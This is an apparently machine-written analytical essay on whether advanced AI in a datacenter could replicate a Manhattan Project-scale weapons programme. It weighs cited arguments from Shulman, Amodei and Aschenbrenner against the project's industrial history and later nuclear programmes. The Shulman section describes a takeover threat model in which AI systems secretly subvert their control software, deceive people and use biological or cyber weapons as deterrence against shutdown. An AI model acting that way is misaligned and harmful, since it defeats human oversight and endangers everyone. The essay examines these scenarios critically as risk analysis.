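# Could advanced AI reproduce a Manhattan Project-scale weapons programme inside a single datacenter?

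## What the claim says and who has made it

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its name is now shorthand for any crash effort by thousands of scientists and engineers to build a single weapon. Since 2023, a few AI researchers, the head of a large AI company and a group at an American weapons laboratory have argued, in different forms, that one datacenter running advanced AI could soon do scientific work on that scale.

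Their arguments amount to three claims. The research claim is that a datacenter could do a weapons programme's intellectual work, meaning theory, calculation, design, planning and interpreting results. The whole-programme claim is that AI could also replace the factories, test sites and workforce, by running robots and building more of them. The low-industry claim is that a datacenter could give its owner the strategic power of a nuclear arsenal through non-nuclear weapons that need few factories, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks. Evidence that uranium plants are slow and expensive to build would greatly weaken the whole-programme claim but would not affect the low-industry claim.

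### Datacenters, agents and inference compute

A datacenter is a building, or a cluster of buildings, that holds many thousands of computer chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. An AI developer first uses the chips to train a model, which takes weeks or months, and then to run the model to do work. The computing power used to run it is called inference compute. One copy of a finished model needs only a small part of the machinery that trained it, so a company with a training cluster can run a great many copies at once. Adding another copy takes only spare chips, whereas a country that wants another physicist has to wait about twenty-five years for one to grow up and study.

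The copies would work as AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a small laboratory that ran this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 acted as principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group. GPT-6 Astra did the calculations on a supercomputer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked as the experimentalist from the computer attached to the instrument, and Claude Opus 5 was the manager. People assembled the apparatus, wrote a description of its capabilities, and set the voltage and power limits. So agents already fill most of the roles in a research group, at least in a physics experiment that a computer can operate once somebody has built it.

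### Why mass research needs a cheap check

A datacenter can produce ideas in enormous numbers, but they are worth little unless somebody can sort the good ones from the bad. This is easier when there is a fast, inexpensive and reliable way to test whether a proposed solution works. Factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a large number, is a standard example. Much of the world's encryption relies on its difficulty. Finding the factors may be beyond any existing computer, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication.

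Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, use factoring to show how AI might change the economics of research. All three work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the wartime project designed its bombs. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together come up with one promising new approach a year. Even at that pace, which is very fast for such a hard problem, each long shot costs about a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

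On those figures, one human idea costs as much as about three million machine ideas. The agents would cost less per success even if each of their attempts were only a millionth as likely to succeed as one of the human team's. Generous and colleagues call this "scientific strip-mining".

The calculation depends on how the ideas are checked. If the check wrongly passes one bad idea in ten thousand, three million attempts would yield about three hundred false successes, which people would have to work through by some slower method. If each check is a physical experiment costing $10,000, testing a thousand ideas costs $10 million, and the cost of generating them hardly matters. The value of more attempts also depends on their variety, since three million versions of one bad idea are worth no more than the first.

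Generous and colleagues put the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast) and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class as factoring. That seems optimistic. A computer can score a detection method against old recordings in seconds, but a navy would want to test it at sea before relying on it.

The Los Alamos authors hold the research claim, but cautiously. As of November 2025, they knew of no case in which AI had produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They write that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover about such problems. They propose trying it in a dedicated AI research facility for the national laboratories.

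### Shulman's argument from physical stocks

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, made the low-industry claim in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He imagines an AI takeover in which AI systems have secretly subverted the software meant to control them. They can think on a vast scale, but they have no army, and people could still destroy the buildings that house them. Shulman asks how such systems would turn thought into hard power, by which he means the ability to refuse human interference.

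Shulman begins with computer chips. Better software improves the performance of every chip already installed, while better chip design helps only with chips not yet made. Anyone with a large surplus of cognitive labour and little else will therefore work on software first. Shulman argues more generally that such a surplus favours uses that do not depend on large existing stocks of physical things.

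Shulman then applies the rule to weapons. Cyberattacks come first because they need little beyond computers and knowledge. Biological weapons come second, and Shulman says they depend less on large amounts of physical equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. A pathogen that spreads by itself doesn't need the munitions and delivery systems that a non-contagious agent such as anthrax requires. Nuclear weapons come far behind because they need uranium mines and centrifuges.

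In the last step of Shulman's argument, an AI able to kill most of humanity would have a deterrent like that of the nuclear superpowers, and a government might hesitate to bomb its datacenters. Shulman thinks this would not be enough for a takeover, but would hold off countermeasures while the AI, or the people it had deceived or bargained with, built up robots and industry. Factories therefore come late in his scenario. When Patel presses him on what an AI could do with stolen money, he readily concedes that tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-scale military.

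The rule about stocks is the best part of this argument, and it applies even without a rogue AI, since a government with a datacenter and no uranium would face the same ranking. The step to biology is weaker. Shulman's evidence is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which made great progress without running new experiments as it went. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and a predicted shape is far from a working organism. Shulman himself says that somebody must still produce the pathogen. He also mentions that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed something like 50,000 people and did not develop very much, which he attributes to the biotechnology of the time. If the difficulty lay instead in handling living material and passing on the skill to do it, abundant AI reasoning would have helped the Soviets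 less than he supposes.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The best-known phrase in this debate comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024 mostly about the good that AI could do, defined the "powerful AI" he expected and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition has several parts:

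- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and programming.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, which includes ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
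- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

The same essay describes what such a country could not do. Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal return, the gain from adding one more unit of something while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he argues that more intelligence likewise adds little when something else is the limit. Cells grow and materials behave at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Sometimes the data do not exist, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Legal rules and human habits slow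 things down, and physical laws cannot be broken. Over time, he thinks, intelligence finds ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing a quicker kind of experiment. He was writing largely about medicine, but a weapons programme would meet most of the same obstacles.

The sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), gives weapons more prominence. Amodei repeats the definition and asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world, taking ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He thinks this country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

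Biology worries Amodei most. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who made the original low-industry claim about 25 years earlier. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, but that the dangerous technologies of the new century would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. In the scenario Amodei fears, humans carry out the work with uplift, the increase in what a person or group can achieve because AI helped them. He took Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements to suggest that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.

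Amodei mainly discusses nuclear weapons as something AI might neutralise. He suggests that a country of geniuses might find ways to locate and strike missile submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear forces, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. He says he is unsure about all of this and that the deterrent may well hold. He also fears swarms of millions or billions of armed drones. Building those would require manufacturing on a huge scale, so this concern falls outside the claim that little industry would be needed.

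He responds to the obvious objection that the geniuses have no bodies by saying they could take control of existing robotic infrastructure such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. He adds that people already do a good deal on behalf of others they have never met. This is a reasonable reply about influence and control but a weak one about making weapons, because self-driving cars cannot enrich uranium and a fleet of robots would first have to be built in a factory.

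Press summaries have tended to blur the distinction between directing production and carrying it out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said the geniuses would be able to build things autonomously, including "biological agents or weapons systems". Amodei's definition is narrower, because his models direct, order and control, while existing equipment and people make the things.

### Robot factories and wonder weapons

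The whole-programme claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In its chapter *The free world must prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would do the inventing, and rapidly multiplying robot factories would build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

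Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. The war shows how much a technological lead can be worth, but the coalition won with guided bombs, sensors and aircraft that industry had already built and soldiers had already learned to use. We can't infer from it what a lead that exists only as designs on a server would be worth, so his forecast depends on the robot factories. He allows that unknown frictions could slow things down. Situational Awareness also contains a fallback that needs much less industry, in which the first superintelligent systems might be decisive before they were widely deployed, through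 a limited number of drones, new biological weapons, or hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces.

RAND, an American research organisation that has advised the military since the 1940s, uses the term "wonder weapon" for a breakthrough of this kind, a new capability that gives its owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a subcommittee of the US Senate that advanced AI might lead to the sudden emergence of such a weapon. His example involves only software. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. An attacker with that much talent might find and exploit so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not strike back with cyberattacks of its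 own.

Mitre presents this low-industry claim as a possibility to plan for, but his testimony also contains two of the better reasons to doubt it. He says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than being first to invent it. He also says that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, although he expects AI agents to take over some of the practical steps. In his spoken remarks, he advised the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon itself, and stressed that this means giving its own people enough computing power to experiment.

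*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published statements into three schools of thought. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise every rival cheaply. The "extinction doctrine" also forecasts very powerful AI but expects people to lose control of it. The "replacement doctrine" expects AI to automate a large share of human work without producing any military technology that lets one country prevail over all others. The survey also lists the weapons that believers in dominance foresee, without separating those that need little industry, such as cyberattacks, from those that need a great deal, such as massive drone swarms. Much of the list comes from RAND and Aschenbrenner, so it records what believers expect but adds no independent evidence that they are right.

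### "A Manhattan Project for AI" means something else

In discussions of AI, "Manhattan Project" far more often means a state programme to build AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke in February 2025 of "Manhattan Project 2". Aschenbrenner uses the comparison this way too. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* compares governments' slow awakening to AI with the years when the physicist Leo Szilard could get few people to take an atomic bomb seriously.

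All of these treat AI as what the project makes, whereas the claim examined here treats AI as the workforce and a weapon as the product. The more common usage is still sometimes instructive. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that scientists supplied the wartime breakthroughs while the Army built, secured and supplied the secret cities. Any version of the claim has to account for the Army's work as well as the scientists'.

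In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defence publication War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons need more care. She grants that the analogy rightly draws attention to how much can depend on one person, whether a president with sole authority to launch or a company head deciding to release a model. But she thinks it misleads about how harm occurs. A launch order kills directly and within the hour, while harm from a released model comes later, through users who misuse it, and nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to making such a capability available to the general public. She lists the Manhattan Project framing among the parts of the analogy that analysts have examined too little.

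The analogy has a further drawback for this question. People commonly remember the wartime project as the work of physicists at blackboards, and anyone who starts from that picture will assume that thinking was the scarce ingredient. That assumption can be checked against the facts.

### What the cases have to settle

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that sets its finishing date. If thinking takes up a share f of that path, and AI does the thinking s times as fast, the project takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original time, assuming nothing else changes.

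A hypothetical ten-year weapons programme would shrink to about thirteen months with an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than its staff, if thinking takes up 90 percent of the critical path. If thinking takes up 30 percent, the programme would still take about seven years, and making the AI another thousand times faster would save less than two weeks. The formula assumes that the physical steps stay the same, but a clever enough design might shorten or eliminate a step, which is what Amodei means by intelligence finding a way around its limits. Shulman's choice of weapon is an attempt to start with a large f.

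So the cases that follow need to establish three things. The first is how much of a real weapons programme was thinking, and whether the thinking was what slowed it down. The second is how much of that thinking a real datacenter can supply, at what quality, and for which problems the answers can be easily checked. The third is how much of the rest, meaning the materials, plants, tests and trained workers, machines under AI control could take over.

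## The Manhattan Project and its division between research and industry

The Manhattan Project spent about 9 percent of its money on laboratories. Most of the rest went on making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon requires. This split is a good reason to doubt that a datacenter could have saved much of the project's cost. It might still have saved time, because delays at a small laboratory can hold up a much larger industrial effort, as nearly happened with Los Alamos in 1944.

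### Sites, people and money

Most of the Manhattan Project's work took place at three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, eventually in three plants that each used a different method. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in nuclear reactors. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs and built them from the material that Oak Ridge and Hanford sent. University laboratories, mainly at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia, did the earlier research and continued to advise the companies that built and ran the plants.

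In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) took his employment figures from a once-secret postwar report on personnel. The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, less than two years after the bomb had been little more than an idea. Hanford's construction force turned over at about 20 percent a month, so the contractors had to keep hiring to maintain their workforce. They made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of those came before the war ended. If each hire was a different person, about one in 250 Americans worked on the bomb.

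On his graph, Los Alamos accounts for a couple of thousand people at most, or around 2 percent of the peak workforce. The other 98 percent included engineers, draughtsmen and clerks as well as manual labourers. At one Oak Ridge plant, young women from local high schools watched control panels, two panels each. Software could watch those panels today, but only after somebody had built the plant.

The costs come from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks them down by site.

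| Site or purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | |

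Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, converts the total to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, which would be roughly $40 billion today. Measured against the economy, the effort looks larger. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put peak spending at about 0.4 percent of American GDP. The same share came to about $122 billion a year in 2025, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

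The 9 percent for laboratories consists of Los Alamos, the research and development line, and a research laboratory at Oak Ridge that the table counts under that site. This figure overstates spending on thinking in some ways and understates it in others. Half of Los Alamos's spending went on buildings and equipment, and its staff did a great deal of physical work. The companies' own engineers also did an enormous amount of design, but their salaries are presumably counted in the cost of the plants.

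Wellerstein also separates building costs from running costs. About 73 percent of the money went on construction and other one-off purchases. The United States had therefore paid mostly for a system that could keep producing bombs, and the three it exploded in the summer of 1945 were the first it produced. Anyone who wanted a single bomb might have built less, though a working plant has a minimum size.

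Some of the project's physical demands do not appear in spending figures. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use in its place. Other demands have been exaggerated. Cameron Reed went back to the electricity records and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of all the electricity generated in the country, as Wellerstein points out. *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's history (Gosling, 2010), puts the share at one-seventh.

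### How Groves and Oppenheimer ran it

Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command of the project in September 1942 and controlled its sites, contracts, money, security and deadlines. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos and its scientific work. The two had to negotiate the limits of each other's authority. The first plan was to run the laboratory on military lines with the scientists as commissioned officers, but some of the physicists Oppenheimer most wanted objected. Groves and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never took it over. Under their agreement, Oppenheimer would supervise all the scientific work, and the Army would maintain and guard the post.

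Groves usually left technical choices to others but set the deadlines. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago laboratory a week to settle on a reactor design, and said that even a wrong decision was better than none. He also assigned the plants to industrial companies. DuPont took on plutonium production for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Chicago physicists who had pioneered the reactor largely became DuPont's consultants and resented it.

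During that October visit, Groves asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves later compared himself to a caterer who must be ready to serve between ten and a thousand guests.

Groves pursued rival methods at the same time. Conant had already argued in May 1942 that the ways of making fissile material looked equally promising, so dropping any of them might mean unknowingly backing the slowest. In November the project's leaders dropped one method, the centrifuge, because the test machines kept breaking. They sent three others straight to full-scale construction without the usual pilot plants. Los Alamos did much the same with bomb designs. It put most of its effort into the gun, a fairly simple design, and kept a small group working on a harder one, implosion,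 as a backup. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves's rule that when choosing between a good method and a promising one, the project should "build both". Groves said that time mattered more than money.

Groves also kept the groups apart. Many employees did not know what they had been making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Inside Los Alamos, however, Oppenheimer insisted that scientists talk freely, and the whole scientific staff met at a weekly colloquium. Groves accepted this mainly for morale.

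Keeping groups separate caused at least one serious delay. The physicist Philip Abelson was working for the Navy on a fourth way of enriching uranium, but Roosevelt had ordered the Navy kept out of the bomb project. Groves did not know how far Abelson had got until Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944. Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's process, which could not enrich uranium enough on its own, as a first step for the plants at Oak Ridge. Secrecy was only partly to blame for the delay, because official reviewers had looked at the method in 1940, 1942 and 1943. Each time they judged it as a competitor to the other methods and ranked it below them.

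### What the project was waiting for

For most of the 1930s, progress towards an atomic bomb depended entirely on thinking and laboratory experiments. Levin and Maas argue that the American government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Fission had not yet been discovered, so nobody could have known what to spend the money on.

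By the end of 1942, the project's leaders were no longer waiting for research results before ordering construction. On 1 December, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plants, the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, had advised him that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 but probably not sooner.

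A shortage of enriched uranium then delayed the uranium bomb for a long time. Builders broke ground on the first enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in February 1943. When its equipment started up that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and electrical coils shorted out, and in December Groves shut down the first production unit. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The second and larger plant was held up because nobody could manufacture one of its components to the required quality. By July 1944, Lenfle notes, the design of the uranium gun was well advanced and under control. Oak Ridge did not deliver enough uranium for one bomb until late July 1945, so for about a year better bomb designers could not have made the weapon ready any sooner.

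Plutonium better supports the research claim. Scientists at Los Alamos had expected a gun-type bomb to work with either uranium or plutonium, and had tested that assumption on tiny samples made in a Berkeley laboratory. In April 1944 they received the first reactor-made plutonium, from Oak Ridge, and it behaved differently. By July their measurements had established that a plutonium gun would not work. Hanford, then under construction at enormous expense, was about to produce plutonium, but there was no working bomb design that could use it.

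The Manhattan Project had spent nearly half of its eventual budget before its leaders knew that their main plan for plutonium had failed. Monthly accounts from the official history, which Groves's biographer Stan Norris posted beneath Wellerstein's article on employment, add up to about $880 million by the end of July 1944.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and put most of it to work on implosion. For the next month, he made sure the laboratory could return to the abandoned work if the measurements turned out to be wrong. The implosion design was more or less final by 28 February 1945, and the laboratory tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July.

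For those seven months or so, research was on the critical path or very close to it. But plutonium production at Hanford was also late. A shortage of workers had stopped construction of its plutonium separation buildings in the summer of 1943, and the first two were not finished until December 1944. Enough plutonium for the test reached Los Alamos only in the first half of 1945. If Oppenheimer's staff had solved implosion in a week in July 1944, they would still have spent the autumn and winter waiting for plutonium.

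Two early forecasts are weak further evidence that the project's finishing date depended mainly on how fast it could build and start up its plants. In November 1942, DuPont told Groves that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 under the best of circumstances, but that it thought the chances low. A month later, Bush gave much the same date for the bomb. Both forecasts were roughly right, although neither DuPont nor Bush knew that implosion would be needed.

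### How much faster thinking would have helped

With f again as the thinking share of the critical path and s as the AI's speed advantage, the speed-up of the whole project, S, is

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. With f = 0.3 and s = 100, the denominator is 0.7 + 0.003, and S is about 1.4. The table below shows the results for different values of f, applied to the 31 months between Roosevelt's approval and the July 1945 test.

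| Share that is thinking (f) | Speed-up if s = 100 | Limit for an infinitely fast AI | Length of a 31-month project if s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 28 months |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.5 months |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 3.4 months |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 19 days |

When thinking takes up three-tenths of the path (f = 0.3), an AI that thinks ten times faster than people (s = 10) already gives a speed-up of 1.37, close to the limit. Raising s above 100 makes a large difference only when thinking takes up more than nine-tenths of the path.

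The record allows a rough guess at f. If the whole period from the plutonium crisis of July 1944 to the implosion design of February 1945 counts as thinking, that is about seven and a half months out of 31, so f is about a quarter and S is about 1.3. Both are higher if the project is dated from October 1941, when Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. The next 14 months or so were largely research. If all of that counts as thinking too, f is almost half for a 45-month project, and S is a little under 2.

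Both estimates overstate how much time AI would save, because much of the work they count as thinking was experiment. Fermi's reactor needed 400 tons of graphite, and shortages of graphite and uranium delayed it. Work on implosion involved a long series of physical trials as well as calculation. The formula also assumes a single chain of steps, but the project had several running in parallel. Once AI had shortened the research, the completion date would have depended on the next slowest chain, which in 1944 was plutonium production at Hanford.

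Dividing the project into research and industry understates what an AI could have contributed, because plant engineers also had to do research. Some of Oak Ridge's worst delays came from research problems that were still unsolved when the factory was half built. Laboratories worked for years on the material and manufacture of the missing component in the second enrichment plant. An AI might have suggested better candidates, but somebody would still have had to make and test each one.

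### Whether better knowledge could have saved factories

The best objection to this arithmetic is that the number of factories was not fixed. Groves built so many factories because he did not know which method would work or how much material a bomb would need. If he had known more in 1942, he could have built fewer plants and had less trouble starting them.

If Groves had known from the start that plutonium alone would be enough, he could have left out Oak Ridge's three enrichment plants and the headquarters and utilities that supported them. He could also have left out the heavy water plants, which he built as insurance for the Hanford reactors and hardly used during the war. By the Brookings figures, the rest of the project cost about $700 million, a little over a third of the actual total. On this view, a datacenter would be useful mainly for working out which plants are unnecessary.

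The formula can accommodate this. If better knowledge also makes the physical steps r times faster, then

S = 1/((1 − f)/r + f/s)

With f = 0.3 and s = 100 as before, halving the time taken by the physical steps (r = 2) raises the overall speed-up from 1.4 to 2.8, which no increase in s alone could do. If the reply is right, an AI's effect on the factories would matter far more than how fast it thinks.

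Abelson's process is the strongest evidence for it. Once Groves decided to use the process, he gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant made up of 21 copies of one the Navy had already designed. The plant began producing in early 1945 and cost about $16 million, less than 1 percent of the project's budget. Oak Ridge's largest plant, which used a method nobody had yet made to work, took about 19 months from the first site work to its first output and cost $512 million. Lenfle thinks the decision to combine the processes very probably saved the uranium bomb. Combining them seems to have needed no new discovery, only somebody who knew about all the methods and asked whether they could work in sequence. A large team of AI agents with access to every file might well have seen that option in 1942.

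However, this comparison makes the small plant look better than it was, because it did only the easiest part of the enrichment and ran on steam from a power station that workers had almost finished building for the larger plant.

Other parts of the record fit the reply less well. The three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge started as rivals, but by the spring of 1945 uranium was passing through all of them in turn, so none was redundant. Groves could have done without one only if another had worked much better than any of them did, and knowing which was best would not have made it work better.

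Leaving out a duplicate plant also saves more money than time. When plants are built at the same time, cancelling the slower one does not bring the finishing date forward unless they compete for the same workers and materials, as the Manhattan Project's plants did. Hanford was short of labour in the summer of 1943, and builders from a cancelled Oak Ridge plant might have helped finish it sooner. It is unclear how much sooner, since many of them would probably have quit.

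Better knowledge did not always reduce the amount of industry the project needed. In the second half of 1942, Oppenheimer's theorists concluded that a bomb needed about twice as much material as they had thought six months earlier. In July 1943, Oppenheimer warned that the requirement was three times the earlier estimates. Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic enrichment plant in response. If he had known the right figure at the start, he would have built on that scale sooner, which might have saved time but would not have reduced the number of factories needed.

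The most serious difficulty is that the project's scientists and engineers could learn some of what they needed only from its own plants. Physicists suspected early on that plutonium might cause trouble in a gun-type bomb, but they could not measure how much until a reactor had made some, and by then Hanford was well under way. Similarly, engineers at Oak Ridge discovered the rust and sediment in the cooling oil only when the magnets failed. A pilot plant would have caught many such faults, but Groves had skipped that stage to save time. In 1943, checking the design of a uranium plant required building at least a small one.

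The advantage of trying many approaches at once has a similar limit. RAND economists who studied parallel development in the 1950s, with the bomb as a leading example, concluded that the benefit fell quickly after three or four attempts. They were considering weapons and aircraft, where each attempt is expensive. A datacenter could study thousands of plant designs cheaply, and choosing better ones to build would produce some of the savings described above. But the chosen plants would still have to be built before anyone knew whether they worked.

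The record supports the reply more on cost than on time. Perfect foresight might have cut the cost by half or more. How much time it would have saved is harder to judge, but even a project that built only Hanford, without mistakes, would have needed a large part of those 31 months for construction and start-up.

A country starting today would also get much of this benefit without AI. It would already know that a bomb is possible and that both materials work, and small teams have since shown that they can do the design work. Much of the research that held up the wartime project is therefore already done, which leaves AI less to speed up. For a nuclear programme now, f is probably lower than it was in 1942.

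## Nuclear programmes that had a design but lacked the material

In the 1960s, a few newly qualified physicists at an American weapons laboratory designed an atomic bomb from published sources in about three person-years. The exercise involved no fissile material. Iraq and Libya later spent years and far more money trying to produce fissile material, and neither made enough for a single bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

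By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons. American analysts called the question of who might follow them the "Nth country" problem. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, set up an experiment to study it. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* quotes the aim from the declassified report, which was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone. The weapon had to be good enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations.

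The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified government records, has pieced together the story from the parts that were not censored. In the spring of 1964, Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two recent PhDs on one-year appointments. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. A committee of laboratory staff oversaw the work and communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a visible reaction.

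The experiment lasted three years instead of the planned one, and ended in spring 1967 with a "hypothetical test". According to Fulton's State Department memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, the physicists worked on it part-time. James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who edited the final report, told them afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

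Los Alamos had needed a couple of thousand people for more than two years. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden recognised that they had two advantages over it: they knew a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published physics and engineering to draw on. By the mid-1960s, before anyone had a useful AI, the open literature had already removed the need for most of the scientists.

This makes the research claim more plausible but less important. An AI agent that can run a physics experiment could probably do much of what three young physicists did with a good library, but that would save a government only about three person-years of work.

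The report estimated that the imaginary country's largest expense would be making plutonium. The plant would have cost about $60 million in the prices of the time, plus around $10 million a year to run, including several hundred salaries. If each physicist had cost the laboratory $50,000 a year, which is surely more than it paid, the design would have cost a quarter of 1 percent as much as the plant. A government could also have done the design work while it was building the plant, in which case faster designers would not have produced the first bomb any sooner.

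The experiment stopped at the design. The report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the parts, but nobody made them or tested the bomb, so the favourable verdict rested on the judgement of Livermore's own experts. The experimenters thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. So AI might matter most to a group that could not recruit such people. Most governments could recruit them, and might have got an answer sooner. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that the team had chosen the harder of two approaches partly because it was more interesting, and that a real government might care more about speed.

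Recent expert assessments agree that design is the smaller problem. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), draws on a year of surveys and interviews with weapons specialists about the next five to ten years. It summarises AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI can help with design, simulation and running plants, but somebody still has to obtain and process the fissile material. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, also identifies access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of knowledge. Both assessments rest on judgement rather than measurement, and they are not independent, because the Forum held its expert workshops jointly with VCDNP. AI companies also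 have an interest in finding that the main obstacle is material rather than knowledge their products could supply.

### Iraq and Libya

*Unclear Physics*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, compares the nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya, drawing on archives and interviews with scientists and officials in both countries. The New York Review of Books noted in its review that Libya had the money for such a programme, while Iraq had both the money and the scientists. Iraq almost succeeded and Libya did not come close, according to the Wilson Center's announcement of her seminar on the book.

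Her explanation is mainly political. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both weakened their states to keep power in their own hands. According to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, published by Stanford University's security research centre, CISAC, Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions altogether. Without working institutions, neither could easily tell what his nuclear programme was doing, and managing it in detail was very costly. VCDNP's summary of one of her talks adds that neither leader made the bomb his top priority.

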